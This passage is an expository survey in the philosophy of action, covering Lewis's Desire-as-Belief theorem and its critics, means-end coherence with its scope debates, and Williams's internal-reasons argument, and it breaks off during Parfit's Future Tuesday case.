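Hájek and Pettit add that requiring the two numbers only to be close does not help, because the gap can be large. Suppose the dean had said instead that "Meane got the job" and "it was good" were not both true. Then the probability that it was good would be 1/3, but the probability that it was good given that he got the job would be 0. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) reaches a related negative result, that only someone with settled opinions or no preferences could satisfy the thesis.

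Lewis's theorem is a problem for someone who thinks that a rational person's desire for each thing exactly matches her confidence that it is good. Graham Oddie, for example, held up this match as an ideal of harmony between desire and value judgement. Many anti-Humeans hold views that don't require it. McDowell and Dancy are not committed to any equation between degrees of desire and degrees of belief, and Gregory ties the strength of a desire to how weighty the person takes her reason to be, not to how confident she is that she has one.

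### Is Invariance true?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance because it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory as he usually stated it, in which learning that something is true changes how desirable it is. Jeffrey gave every tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", a desirability of zero, since it is never news. Suppose someone thinks rain is as likely as not, and rain has a desirability of 4 and no rain a desirability of −4. These average to zero. If the forecast raises the probability of rain to 0.9, the average must still be zero, so the desirability of rain falls to 0.8 and that of no rain to −7.2. Once she is certain that it will rain, the desirability of rain is zero.

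Lewis could answer that this depends on where we put the zero of the desirability scale. His proof keeps the value of each possible world fixed, so the desirability of a tautology changes as things look better or worse. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that one could interpret Jeffrey's framework in roughly this way, though they consider that interpretation non-standard.

Adopting Jeffrey's zero would do little to help a defender of Desire-as-Belief. If everything becomes neutral once we are certain of it, the thesis implies that whenever we learn that something has happened, our confidence that it is good must move to the same neutral value. If we learned that a friend had been rescued, we would have to be exactly as confident that her rescue was good as we would have been that her drowning was good if we had learned that she had drowned.

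Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, instead separate propositions about ordinary facts from propositions about value, and treat each possible world as a complete set of facts paired with a complete set of values. If a person's opinions about facts and values are independent, learning only facts never changes her opinions about value, so Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both hold. The dean's remark causes trouble because it is about both facts and values.

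Bradley and List argue that Invariance is implausible when facts and values are correlated in someone's opinions. In their example, people who are poor sprinters but good high-jumpers prefer worlds in which the scoring of a decathlon favours jumping. If they learned that they were going to sprint well, they might prefer scoring that favours sprinting. Bradley and List therefore think that Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is implausible.

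Bradley and List's reply shows that the contradiction can be avoided, but their way of keeping both principles applies to few of the things people want. For example, whether it would be good for Meane to get the job depends on how well he would teach and whom he would drive away, so learning ordinary facts about him *should* change your mind about it. Bradley and List seem aware of this, since they consider the thesis least objectionable when restricted to complete descriptions of the facts.

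### Two friends in the water

Bradley and Stefánsson also have an objection to Desire-as-Belief that does not use Invariance. In their example, you are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about saving Bob. Saving both also seems about twice as desirable as saving one. But if desirability equals the probability of being good, it can never exceed 1, so your confidence that saving Ann would be good can be at most about 1/2. If six friends fall overboard, the limit for each falls to about 1/6.

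One could insist that saving both friends is only slightly better than saving one, but few people would accept this. The example suggests that the simple thesis goes wrong because it treats goodness as all or nothing. The probability that something is good is different from how good it is, and how much we want it should depend on both.

### Changing the equation

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a small change to the thesis. The desirability of A should equal the probability that A is good *given that A is true*:

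V(A) = P(A° | A)

In the example of the dean, this number is 1/2 before she speaks, after she speaks, and once you find out that Meane got the job, so the contradiction disappears.

Lewis's 1996 answer is that this version amounts to something else, which he calls Desire by Necessity. Consider a single, completely specific possible world. Given that it is actual, the proposition that it is good is either certainly true or certainly false, so its desirability is 1 or 0. Let G be the set of all worlds whose desirability is 1. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of anything else is just the probability of G given that thing:

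V(A) = P(G | A)

On this view, everyone necessarily wants the world to be in G, and wants other things to the extent that they are signs of G. Lewis grants that this is a form of anti-Humeanism, presumably because Humeans think people could have had quite different basic desires, but he denies that it is the right form. He seems right, because on this view new beliefs would only redirect a desire everyone already has, much as learning that the café is open redirects a desire for coffee.

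Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows for degrees of goodness. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. His **Desire-as-Expectation** thesis is:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

You can now be almost certain that saving Ann would be good and still think that saving both friends would be twice as good. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's equation is Jeffrey's formula with the worlds sorted by how good they are, so anyone who accepts Jeffrey's theory and this way of sorting worlds should accept the equation.

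Philosophers still dispute whether the "desire by necessity" thesis is tenable. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson think that a potential conflict with Jeffrey's theory disappears if the propositions Gᵢ can change their content. On their view, learning something may move the worlds a person is considering to different levels of the scale, even if their order from worst to best stays the same.

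### Causes instead of signs

Jeffrey's formula treats A as evidence. If people carry umbrellas when they expect rain, seeing everyone with an umbrella today may be bad news, although the umbrellas will not make it rain. Causal decision theory instead evaluates A by what *would* happen if A were true. Lewis used a causal theory to say which actions are worth choosing, but he thought Jeffrey's was the right theory of what is desirable.

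Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an anti-Humean could adopt a causal theory of desirability as well. This blocks the proof at Invariance, because learning A can change how probable we think each outcome *would be* if A were true, even though it does not change how probable each outcome is given A. They also suggest that the theorem may apply only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe.

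Williams argues that the causal reply fails on most versions of causal decision theory. If an agent already knows how everything depends causally on everything else, one standard version gives her the same results as Jeffrey's calculation, and Lewis's proof works as before. Williams constructs a similar proof for a version that uses objective chances.

A third version does escape. It relies on the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I tossed this coin a billion times, it would not land heads every time". Some philosophers think we can be certain of this conditional, although there is a tiny chance of a billion heads. Williams imagines a game in which you get two sweets unless the coin lands heads every time, in which case you go to hell. You get one sweet for not playing. If you are certain of the conditional, this version of the theory gives no weight to hell and implies that you should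 play. Williams concludes that it is a bad guide to action. His example depends on a disputed view of conditionals, so it does not quite rule out this version. But the friends in the water are a problem for the causal version of the simple thesis too.

### Goodness that depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but point out that all of them require "A is good" to express the same proposition for every person at every time. If its content can change with the person's state of mind, the proofs do not work. Suppose that someone who calls a thing good means that she approves of it, as G. E. Moore's subjectivist holds. When the dean's remark changes your attitudes, it may also change what you would mean by calling Meane's appointment good. The new proposition could have exactly the probability that the equation requires.

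Lewis anticipated this and thought it too easy, because for any particular state of mind we can nearly always find some proposition whose probability equals the desirability of A. That match gives us no reason to interpret the proposition as the proposition that A is objectively good. He had also complained that a similar theory of conditionals leaves people unable to disagree. If I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we may both be right. Hájek and Pettit reply that people can still argue usefully if they assume they have similar minds, because a difference in attitudes then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

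They think the idea is more attractive for "right" than for "good". Many consequentialists say that the right action is the one with the best expected results, given the agent's information. What is right for her then changes with her information, even if what is good stays the same. This avoids subjectivism about goodness, but it does not fit degrees of desire very well. Someone who knows her probabilities and values can usually work out which action is right in this sense and be nearly certain of it. Yet she may want one right action only slightly more than its alternative, and another far more than its alternative.

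### How much this helps the Humean

Nothing in Lewis's theorem is specific to morality, and A° need not be about objective goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it could be the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Many people who think value depends on desire would like to say that a rational person wants things to the extent she expects them to satisfy her. The theorem threatens this claim in the same way.

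Desire-as-Belief would not refute the Humean view either, even if it were true. Bradley and Stefánsson interpret it as a claim about what rationality requires, and Smith already accepts a requirement of this kind in his account of moral judgement. Even if rational desires followed beliefs about goodness perfectly, we would not know whether a belief had replaced the desire or merely accompanied it.

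The theorem gives the Humean an argument against one way of reducing desire to belief, and that argument depends on Invariance. The theorem does not support the claim that every motivating reason includes a separate desire, or Sinhababu's claim that reasoning cannot produce a desire without starting from one. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept his equation while disagreeing about why some worlds are better than others. A Humean will say that people's desires ultimately determine which worlds are better, and an anti-Humean will deny it. Jeffrey's formula gives the same desirabilities in either case, because it takes the values of the worlds as inputs, whatever their source.

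## From ends to means: what instrumental rationality requires

Jeffrey's formula lets us calculate how desirable a walk to the café is for someone who values coffee. It does not explain how wanting coffee leads her to want the walk. Nagel argues in *The Possibility of Altruism* that this step needs an explanation. He describes a thirsty person who puts a coin in a vending machine. It is not surprising that thirst makes people drink, but it is harder to see why it should make anyone push a metal disc through a slot. The person also understands money and vending machines, but we still need to know how that understanding combines with thirst to produce the action.

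In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay lists three explanations a Humean could offer for why people take the means to their ends. People may simply be built so that a desire for an end and a belief about the means together move them to take the means. The desire and belief may instead produce a new desire, for the means, which then moves them. Or people may have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want, a desire that natural selection would have favoured.

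Nagel and Christine Korsgaard think explanations like these leave something out. Korsgaard points out that we can imagine a being who works out the means to her ends but is not moved by what she discovers, or one whose thirst moves her to do whatever she thinks will keep her thirsty. If we differ from such beings only in how we are built, it is a lucky accident that we go to the vending machine. Rationalists think it is more than an accident. In their view, people can see that using the machine is appropriate, and can use it because they see this.

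### The man who does not want the Picasso

Hume thought that when we call a desire unreasonable, we are really criticising a belief behind it. If he is right, there is no separate norm for getting from ends to means. Smith examines this strategy in his 1988 paper.

Tracing the fault to belief works well for a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink gin mixed with petrol. We say that he shouldn't want to drink what is in the glass, but his only fault is a false belief about it. It also works for a man who wants a Picasso but doesn't recognise the one in front of him, since he lacks a true belief. Smith then changes the case. The man now wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting before him is one, yet has no desire to buy it. Even if all his beliefs are true and he has drawn every conclusion from them that he should, he still seems grossly irrational, and the fault cannot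 be in his beliefs.

Smith compares him with someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, but does not believe that the match is off. We would say she ought to believe it, even if the match is going ahead. So we are criticising how she forms new beliefs from old ones, not just the fact that she has missed a truth. Smith thinks there is a similar norm for forming new desires from old desires and beliefs, and that we cannot reduce it to norms about belief. Roughly, someone who wants an end and believes that a certain action would achieve it ought to want to perform that action.

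The norm is only rough because the other things a person wants can rule out some means. Smith notes that he wants money and believes he could get some by killing his wife and collecting the insurance. He is not irrational for having no desire to kill her. Similarly, the man in the gallery might not be irrational for having no desire to buy the painting if it costs more than his house, so we have to suppose that nothing else he cares about counts against buying it.

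A defender of Hume could say that a man who doesn't want to buy the painting can't really want a Picasso. This is sometimes true, but Korsgaard (1999) explains in *The Myth of Egoism* that if we say it every time, nobody can ever violate the principle that we should take the means to our ends. Anyone who failed to take the means would either not want the end or have made a mistake, like someone who pours white vinegar into a cocktail thinking that it is vodka. There is nothing wrong with that person's will. The principle would then merely describe how beliefs about means affect people. Telling someone that he ought to see a dentist about his tooth would be a prediction that he will go once he understands what the visit is for.

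Smith does not think the Picasso case refutes instrumentalism. An instrumentalist can accept this norm and still deny that reason determines which ends people should have. The case counts only against the more extreme view, which Millgram finds in Hume, that there are no norms of practical reason at all.

### From wanting to intending

Most recent discussions of this norm concern intentions instead of desires. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. Way explains the change in *Instrumental Rationality*. If you want to finish a paper tonight and also to see the last showing of a film, and you can't do both, you will fail to take the means to something you want, but you needn't be irrational. But if you *intend* to finish the paper and don't take the means, something does seem to have gone wrong.

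Philosophers also restrict the norm to means that the person believes are necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can refuse to fly if she plans to go by sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives two cases that show the norm must be restricted further. A dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She doesn't have to intend the pain, because she can expect to remove the tooth without intending to cause pain. A new doctoral student knows that she will have to submit final paperwork in several years, but she doesn't have to intend to do so yet. The norm should therefore apply only when the person believes that she must intend the means now to achieve the end.

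**Means-end coherence** is the requirement not to intend an end, believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means now, and fail to intend that means. There are two ways to write this more exactly. I(E) means that the agent intends an end E, I(M) that she intends a means M, and B that she believes she will achieve E only if she intends M now. R means "rationality requires that", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

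- **Narrow scope:** (I(E) ∧ B) → R(I(M))
- **Wide scope:** R((I(E) ∧ B) → I(M))

On the narrow-scope version, if someone intends the end and has the belief, then rationality requires her to intend the means. On the wide-scope version, rationality requires that *if* she intends the end and has the belief, she intends the means. The wide-scope version forbids intending the end and having the belief without intending the means, but it leaves open which of these attitudes she should change.

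In *Instrumental rationality, symmetry and scope* (2012), Brunero uses the example of someone who intends to pass a test and believes that she must intend to study if she is to pass, but doesn't intend to study. She can become coherent by forming the intention to study, giving up the intention to pass, or ceasing to believe that studying is necessary. Any of these would satisfy the wide-scope requirement, but only intending to study would satisfy the narrow-scope one. If she gives up the intention to pass, the narrow-scope requirement no longer applies to her, but she hasn't met it.

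### When the end is wicked or the means is

Now suppose she believes she will pass only if she cheats. If "rationality requires" implies "she ought", then the narrow-scope version implies that she ought to intend to cheat, just because she intends to pass. Philosophers call this **bootstrapping**, because a person seems to create a reason for doing something wrong merely by adopting an end.

The wide-scope version seems to avoid this result. The student ought to make her attitudes coherent, but she can do so by giving up on the test, so it doesn't follow that she ought to cheat.

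It might follow, however, if she is so desperate to pass that she can't drop her intention, and so sure she needs to cheat that she can't drop that belief. Intending to cheat is then her only way to become coherent. If she ought to be coherent, and people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, she ought to intend to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* reports a reply from Michael Bratman, who thinks the reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern our own lives. In his view, someone who can't revise an end isn't governing herself in that area, so she no longer has a reason to be coherent there. But people can be unable to revise an end without knowing it. If the student deliberates carefully and decides to cheat, she seems to be governing herself, and so to have a reason to be coherent after all.

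A simpler response would be to deny that she ought to do everything rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) traces this suggestion to Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason*. In an example adapted from his, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo's attitudes are incoherent, but we can say so without supposing that Jo has any reason to use a cleaver. This seems right, but it removes most of the reason to prefer the wide-scope version, since the narrow-scope version no longer implies that anyone ought to cheat or kill.

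The wide-scope version can also be challenged directly, because it treats the three ways of becoming coherent alike when they don't seem equally rational. If the student stops believing that she needs to study merely because she would rather not, that is wishful thinking. Giving up on the test seems better, and forming the intention to study seems better still.

Brunero replies that means-end coherence is a local requirement, which he compares to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties. Someone can keep a promise, and so fulfil one duty, by doing something that violates a more important one. Likewise, a student who talks herself out of her belief satisfies means-end coherence but violates the requirement to follow her evidence. That second requirement can explain what is wrong with giving up the belief, so the means-end requirement need not rule it out.

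Giving up the end is less obviously wrong, since people often have good reason to do it. Brunero draws on Bratman's idea that people have general policies for governing their lives as well as particular intentions. Someone who abandons an aim as soon as it calls for effort may be violating one of her own policies. If she has no such policy, Brunero is not inclined to call her instrumentally irrational, though she may be open to criticism on other grounds. That seems right about a student who never cared much about the test. His reply is convincing, so the wide-scope version remains the better statement of what is wrong with the combination of attitudes.

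### Can the instrumental principle stand alone?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Korsgaard argues that practical reason cannot require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends. If she is right, instrumentalism is incoherent, not just incomplete, because it accepts a norm about means but rejects the norms about ends that this norm depends on.

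Suppose a man wants to keep his teeth but will not go to the dentist. If his end is whatever he wants most at the moment, he seems to have chosen comfort over his teeth, and staying at home is an effective means to that end. We can call him irrational only if keeping his teeth is still his end when he has no inclination to pursue it. Korsgaard thinks that wanting to keep them isn't enough to make this true. He must be committed to the end, and the commitment gives him reasons only if something makes the end worth pursuing. We then need a standard for judging ends, which Korsgaard thinks comes from the agent's autonomy, as she believes moral requirements do.

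Her conclusion follows easily if the instrumental principle is what Way calls the **transmission principle**: if you ought to pursue an end and a certain means is necessary for it, you ought to take that means. Way agrees that no instrumentalist could accept this as the only principle of practical reason, because it applies only to people who already ought to pursue something.

But the transmission principle doesn't cover all the cases. Following Wallace's *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason* (2001), Way describes a man who decides to have an affair with his neighbour's wife, although he thinks he shouldn't. He still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means. The principle doesn't apply to harmless choices either. Suppose you could equally well go to the beach or to the mountains, and you decide on the beach. It would be irrational not to take the means to getting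 there, but it isn't true that you ought to go to the beach. According to White's *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020), choices like this create a dilemma. If your intention gives you a reason to take the means, wicked intentions will give people reasons too. If your reasons for taking the means come only from the reasons for going to the beach, it is hard to explain what changes when you choose it over the mountains.

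An instrumentalist can therefore tell Korsgaard that she has the wrong principle. On the wide-scope version, the man with the toothache is incoherent if he intends to keep his teeth, believes he must intend to see the dentist, and doesn't intend to see the dentist, whether or not his teeth are worth keeping. Korsgaard is right that a passing desire isn't enough to make him irrational, but an intention may be, and people can intend things they know are not worth doing. She could still ask why he should care about being coherent.

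### Dreier and the Tortoise

James Dreier answers in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997) that nobody could have a reason to do anything without a principle of this kind. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, reports the version Dreier defends, which he calls M/E. Under M/E, anyone who has a desire and thinks that a certain action will satisfy it ought to perform that action. This resembles Smith's norm but concerns what people do rather than what they want.

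Dreier models his argument on Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). In the story, the Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the original premises are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Adding premises will never help, because he lacks the ability to move from premises to a conclusion.

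Suppose that Ann wants to pass an exam and believes that a course would get her through, but isn't at all moved to take it. Giving her a further desire, to do whatever serves her desires, wouldn't help, because she isn't moved by seeing that an action serves her desires. She could know that taking the course would serve the new desire too, and still not be moved to take it. The same problem affects the suggestion that thirsty people use vending machines because they have a standing desire to take the means to their ends.

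If Ann had no desire to keep her promises, we could in principle give her one, and she would then have a reason, from her own point of view, to keep them. We can't supply what M/E requires by giving her a desire, and without it, no other consideration could give her a reason to act. Dreier concludes that M/E has a special status that moral principles lack.

The argument shows that being moved towards means can't consist in having one more desire, but it is less clear that it favours instrumentalism. Nobody infers from Carroll's story that the rules of logic are the only norms for belief, since a person who reasons perfectly may have accepted her premises on terrible evidence. Similarly, M/E could be indispensable without being the only principle of practical reason. Rationalists can even use Dreier's conclusion against him. If M/E applies to people whatever they desire, at least one norm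 does not depend on desire. *Against All Reason?* describes the resulting challenge that once we accept one such norm, there seems to be no principled reason to refuse others. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that all norms depend on desires, but not for an instrumentalist who claims only that reason can't assess ultimate ends.

### Doubts about the requirement

Joseph Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth because he thinks it is not a distinct kind of rationality. In his view, if you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would facilitate it. The student has a reason to study because of whatever makes passing worthwhile, and her intention to pass gives her no additional reason.

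Raz's view explains why a wicked end gives nobody a reason to take the means, but the step from reasons for an end to reasons for the means is not always so simple. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and must accept the invitation to do so, but if he accepted, he would almost certainly never write the review. Many people think that he therefore ought to decline, although accepting is a necessary means to something he ought to do.

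Niko Kolodny accepts that rationality requires coherence but doubts that we have any reason to be coherent. A general tendency towards coherence may be useful, but this would not give us a reason to be coherent on each occasion. Way has suggested elsewhere that someone who intends an end without intending the means wastes effort, because she keeps monitoring her progress towards something she won't achieve. This is true of the student, though the wasted effort seems too small to explain how irrational she appears.

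Kolodny explains away the sense that she must do something. On his account, when we tell her that she is being incoherent, we draw her attention to what she already thinks she has reason to do. She may believe that she has good reason to study, or good reason to forget about the test, and she feels the force of that belief, while the requirement to be coherent has no force of its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who intends to kill her boss and believes that she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee, which she does not yet intend to do. She knows that she ought to drop the plan, but she decides to poison the coffee instead. She has gone against her own judgement about her reasons, yet she is no longer means-end incoherent. This is hard to explain if means-end coherence is only a matter of following such judgements.

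Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that much of the reasoning philosophers call instrumental isn't about means. If I intend to respect your privacy, I may decide to knock before entering your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in on this occasion, and I do it for the sake of something I value, not to bring about a state of affairs in which more privacy is respected. Sylvan thinks that such relations between actions and the values for whose sake people perform them also explain what is rational about intentions that do look instrumental, such as the intention to disarm to bring about peace.

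The example of privacy counts against models on which every action aims at producing a result. The belief-desire model can accommodate it because, on that model, an action can constitute an end. Peace is a harder case for Sylvan's view. Someone who values peace and intends to disarm for its sake would seem irrational if she believed that disarming would start a war. The natural explanation is that she no longer thinks of disarming as a means to peace.

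### Is being moved a response to reasons?

Unlike these critics, Finlay returns to Nagel's original question and argues that there was never a gap between wanting an end and being moved towards the means. Rationalists assume that a desire to drink can explain drinking but not putting a coin in a slot. But many desires aren't for actions. I can want my children to be happy, for example, but their happiness isn't an action I can perform. If this desire motivates me at all, it must motivate me towards *making it the case* that they are happy. And believing that an action is a means to their happiness is roughly the same as believing that it is a way of making this the case. Finlay concludes that being motivated towards an end just is being motivated towards what one believes to be the means, so no further act of reason has to connect them.

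This implies that the man in the gallery is impossible as Smith describes him. Either he doesn't want a Picasso or he has some motivation to buy the one in front of him. Finlay makes this easier to believe by requiring very little for someone to count as motivated. He imagines Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife and never does anything about it. Jason's desire may show only when he is offered a job abroad and the thought of being far from her briefly weighs against taking it. Finlay holds that wanting something involves mental activity of this kind, such as looking for ways to get it or protecting one's chances. The man in the gallery might then be motivated to buy the painting if he merely wonders how he could pay for it.

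On this view, people don't need to recognise a norm to be moved towards the means. They still respond to reasons in a modest sense, because the thirsty person acts on the consideration that the machine will give her a drink, and that consideration counts as a reason because it is connected with what she wants.

Finlay's argument answers Nagel's puzzle about motivation, provided that wanting something involves being motivated towards it. But it doesn't show that means-end coherence is automatic. The student who intends to pass may feel some pull towards her books all evening and still not form the intention to study. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023) also questions whether any norm of reason forbids this. He thinks that people must be able to violate a genuine norm, and that we must be able to reasonably expect them to meet it. He argues that no version of the instrumental norm passes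 both tests. But the student seems to be a counterexample. She can clearly fail to intend to study, and it doesn't seem unreasonable to expect her either to form that intention or to stop intending to pass.

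## Whether reason can assess ends

Means-end coherence concerns how a person's means fit her ends, and leaves open where the ends come from. The woman's desire for coffee supports her walk to the café, and her desire to stay awake and finish a report supports her desire for coffee. If all practical reasoning works this way, it only transmits support that some further end already has. Unless the chain goes on forever or runs in a circle, it must end with something she wants without having reasoned her way to it. Instrumentalists think that a desire must supply this final end, and that all her reasons therefore come from her desires.

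This conclusion needs more than the claim that reasons pass from ends to means. *Instrumental Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that one can accept this claim and still think that people's reasons come ultimately from what is valuable, whether or not they want it. Suppose a madman wants most of all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He ought to press it if his reasons come from his desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable, even though pressing it would be coherent. An instrumentalist therefore has to show that reason cannot determine which ends are worth having.

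### Two ways for a passion to be unreasonable

Hume thinks people can call a passion unreasonable in only two senses. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar but the noise downstairs is only the cat. Or the person may choose means that will not achieve her end, because she is wrong about causes and effects. If she has made neither mistake, reason cannot justify or condemn her passion.

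Hume accepts that, on his view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to ...", to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself. Many instrumentalists would not go as far as the last claim, because they think reason can at least require a person to give up a small satisfaction for the sake of other things she wants more.

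Hume's modern followers need a further argument for the view that reason cannot assess ends. His claim that passions represent nothing is not enough, because a desire may be neither true nor false and still be open to criticism. Fear is not true or false either, but we can ask whether a dog is dangerous enough to justify someone's fear of it, even when she has no false beliefs about the dog.

### Williams on internal reasons

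Bernard Williams gave the most influential modern argument in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He starts with a simple "sub-Humean" view, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it will serve one of her desires. He then refines this view, calling all of a person's motivations her subjective motivational set, or S. An **internal reason** is one that she has only because something in S supports it. An **external reason** would be one that she had whatever S contained.

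One refinement concerns false beliefs. In Williams's version of the gin-and-tonic case, the man mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain this just as they would if the bottle held gin. But Williams thinks the man only believes he has a reason to drink it. In his view, a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the action would satisfy it. The man still acts rationally relative to his belief. People can also have reasons they don't know about, although Williams thinks the unknown fact must bear fairly directly on what they do.

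Williams also expands what counts as deliberation. He agrees with Aurel Kolnai that discovering what would cause an end is not by itself practical reasoning. Suppose the woman wants some entertainment this evening and also wants to visit a friend who is ill. She can think about which plan would be most convenient, whether she could do both by visiting her friend first, and which matters more to her if she can't. She can also work out what her end consists in by thinking about what would make an evening entertaining. If she imagines the evening in detail, she may stop wanting it, or start wanting something that had not occurred to her.

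All of this counts as deliberating from S, which Williams takes to include loyalties, emotional reactions, long-term projects and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, as well as appetites. He is therefore not an instrumentalist in the narrow sense. He says that rationality involves more than means and ends, but he denies that an action can be rational for someone regardless of her existing motivations.

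Williams considers someone who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If his lack of interest doesn't rest on a false belief, and no deliberation from his subjective motivational set (S) would change it, Williams thinks he has no internal reason to take the medicine. He adds that we can seldom know all this about anyone. When we tell such a person that he has a reason to take it, we may be assuming that he must really want to be well.

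### Owen Wingrave

To argue that there are no external reasons, Williams uses a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S would lead him to enlist. Suppose his family insist that the tradition gives him a reason anyway. Williams argues roughly as follows:

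1. If the tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
2. The supposed reason exists even while he has no motivation to enlist, so its existence alone cannot explain his enlisting. He must come to believe in it.
3. Coming to believe in it must give him a new motivation, and must do so because he is thinking about the matter correctly. It is not enough that his family's speeches carry him away.
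4. So the family's claim implies that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would become motivated to enlist, whatever motivations he started with.
5. Rational deliberation has to start from some existing motivation, so this can't be true.

If Owen could reach the new motivation from something in S, his reason would be internal after all.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, which a rationalist will reject. One of the rationalists Smith describes holds that believing that a man is cold and that one could help him is enough to make a fully rational person want to help. Williams would reply that this leaves unexplained what makes the transition from belief to desire rational. He thinks anyone who wants to call others irrational must explain this. The demand is fair, but failing to meet it would not show that no such rational transition exists.

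Williams's own account makes the boundary harder to draw. He allows imagination to create new desires, and accepts that there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. In an example of Darwall's, a student named Roberta starts to care about textile workers after seeing a film. She might have reached her new desire by deliberation from S or by something closer to conversion. Williams thinks that if it is unclear what a person could reach from S, it is also unclear what reasons she has, and that a good theory should leave this unclear.

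Williams also thinks that we lose little by giving up external reasons. We can still tell a man that he is cruel or selfish, or that things would be better if he were not. But Williams says we are bluffing if we call him irrational while admitting that no deliberation from his existing motivations would change him. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a cruel man is overlooking a reason he really has.

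Interpreters disagree about what the argument is. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* sketches four versions of the standard reading, objects to all of them, and proposes another meant to avoid these objections.

### The man who turns on radios

If desires are the source of reasons, wanting something should by itself give a person some reason to pursue it. In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn challenged this with the case of a man who turns on every radio he can find. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he has no other purpose in doing it.

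Quinn thinks that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio. If so, it is hard to see why any other disposition to act would give someone a reason. The woman's desire for coffee must have something that the radio man's disposition lacks. Quinn thinks this is an evaluation, since she sees something good about having coffee and he sees nothing good about a radio's being on. But if her reason comes from what is good about the coffee, it doesn't come from her desire, and we can use reason to assess whether she is right.

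A Humean who accepts Sinhababu's richer account of desire can answer that the radio man has no desire to turn on radios, since he takes no pleasure in doing so. If he were delighted by the thought of radios playing and uneasy in a room with a silent one, it would be much less obvious that he had no reason to turn them on. An opponent can reply that his pleasure would then give him the reason, because pleasure is good. A Humean who holds that desires themselves provide reasons must say that the pleasure matters only because it is part of wanting something.

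Mark Schroeder developed a different answer in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). He holds that for a fact to be a reason for someone to act is for it to help explain why the act would promote something she desires. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. The reason is the dancing, and Ronnie's desire explains why it is a reason for him. This avoids the odd suggestion that Ronnie should think about his own desires when deciding whether to go.

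For Schroeder, wanting something also involves having one's attention drawn to facts that bear on getting it. Nothing about the radios seems to draw the attention of Quinn's man in this way, so Schroeder can deny that the man has a desire. If silent radios do hold the man's attention, Schroeder has to grant that the man has a reason to turn them on.

Schroeder makes this easier to accept by separating a reason's existence from its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with someone who has a reason to improve her college's policy but could do so only by killing an old don who opposes every change. It sounds wrong to say that she has any reason to kill him, but perhaps only because the reasons against it are so much stronger that nobody would bother to mention the one in favour. Similarly, the radio man might have a reason so slight that it would be misleading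 to mention it.

We can test this by imagining that the action involves almost no inconvenience. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to relieve the pain anyway. Even the slightest inconvenience seems enough to decide against giving the second drug, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, not just a weak one. If the slightest inconvenience would likewise make it pointless for the radio man to press the switch, he had no reason to press it. That seems right if he sees nothing good in pressing it. I suspect most readers' sympathy returns just when they imagine him starting to enjoy it.

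### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Quinn's case is about whether a desire can fail to give a reason. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who lacks a desire he seems to have every reason to have. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would. But when planning ahead, he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.

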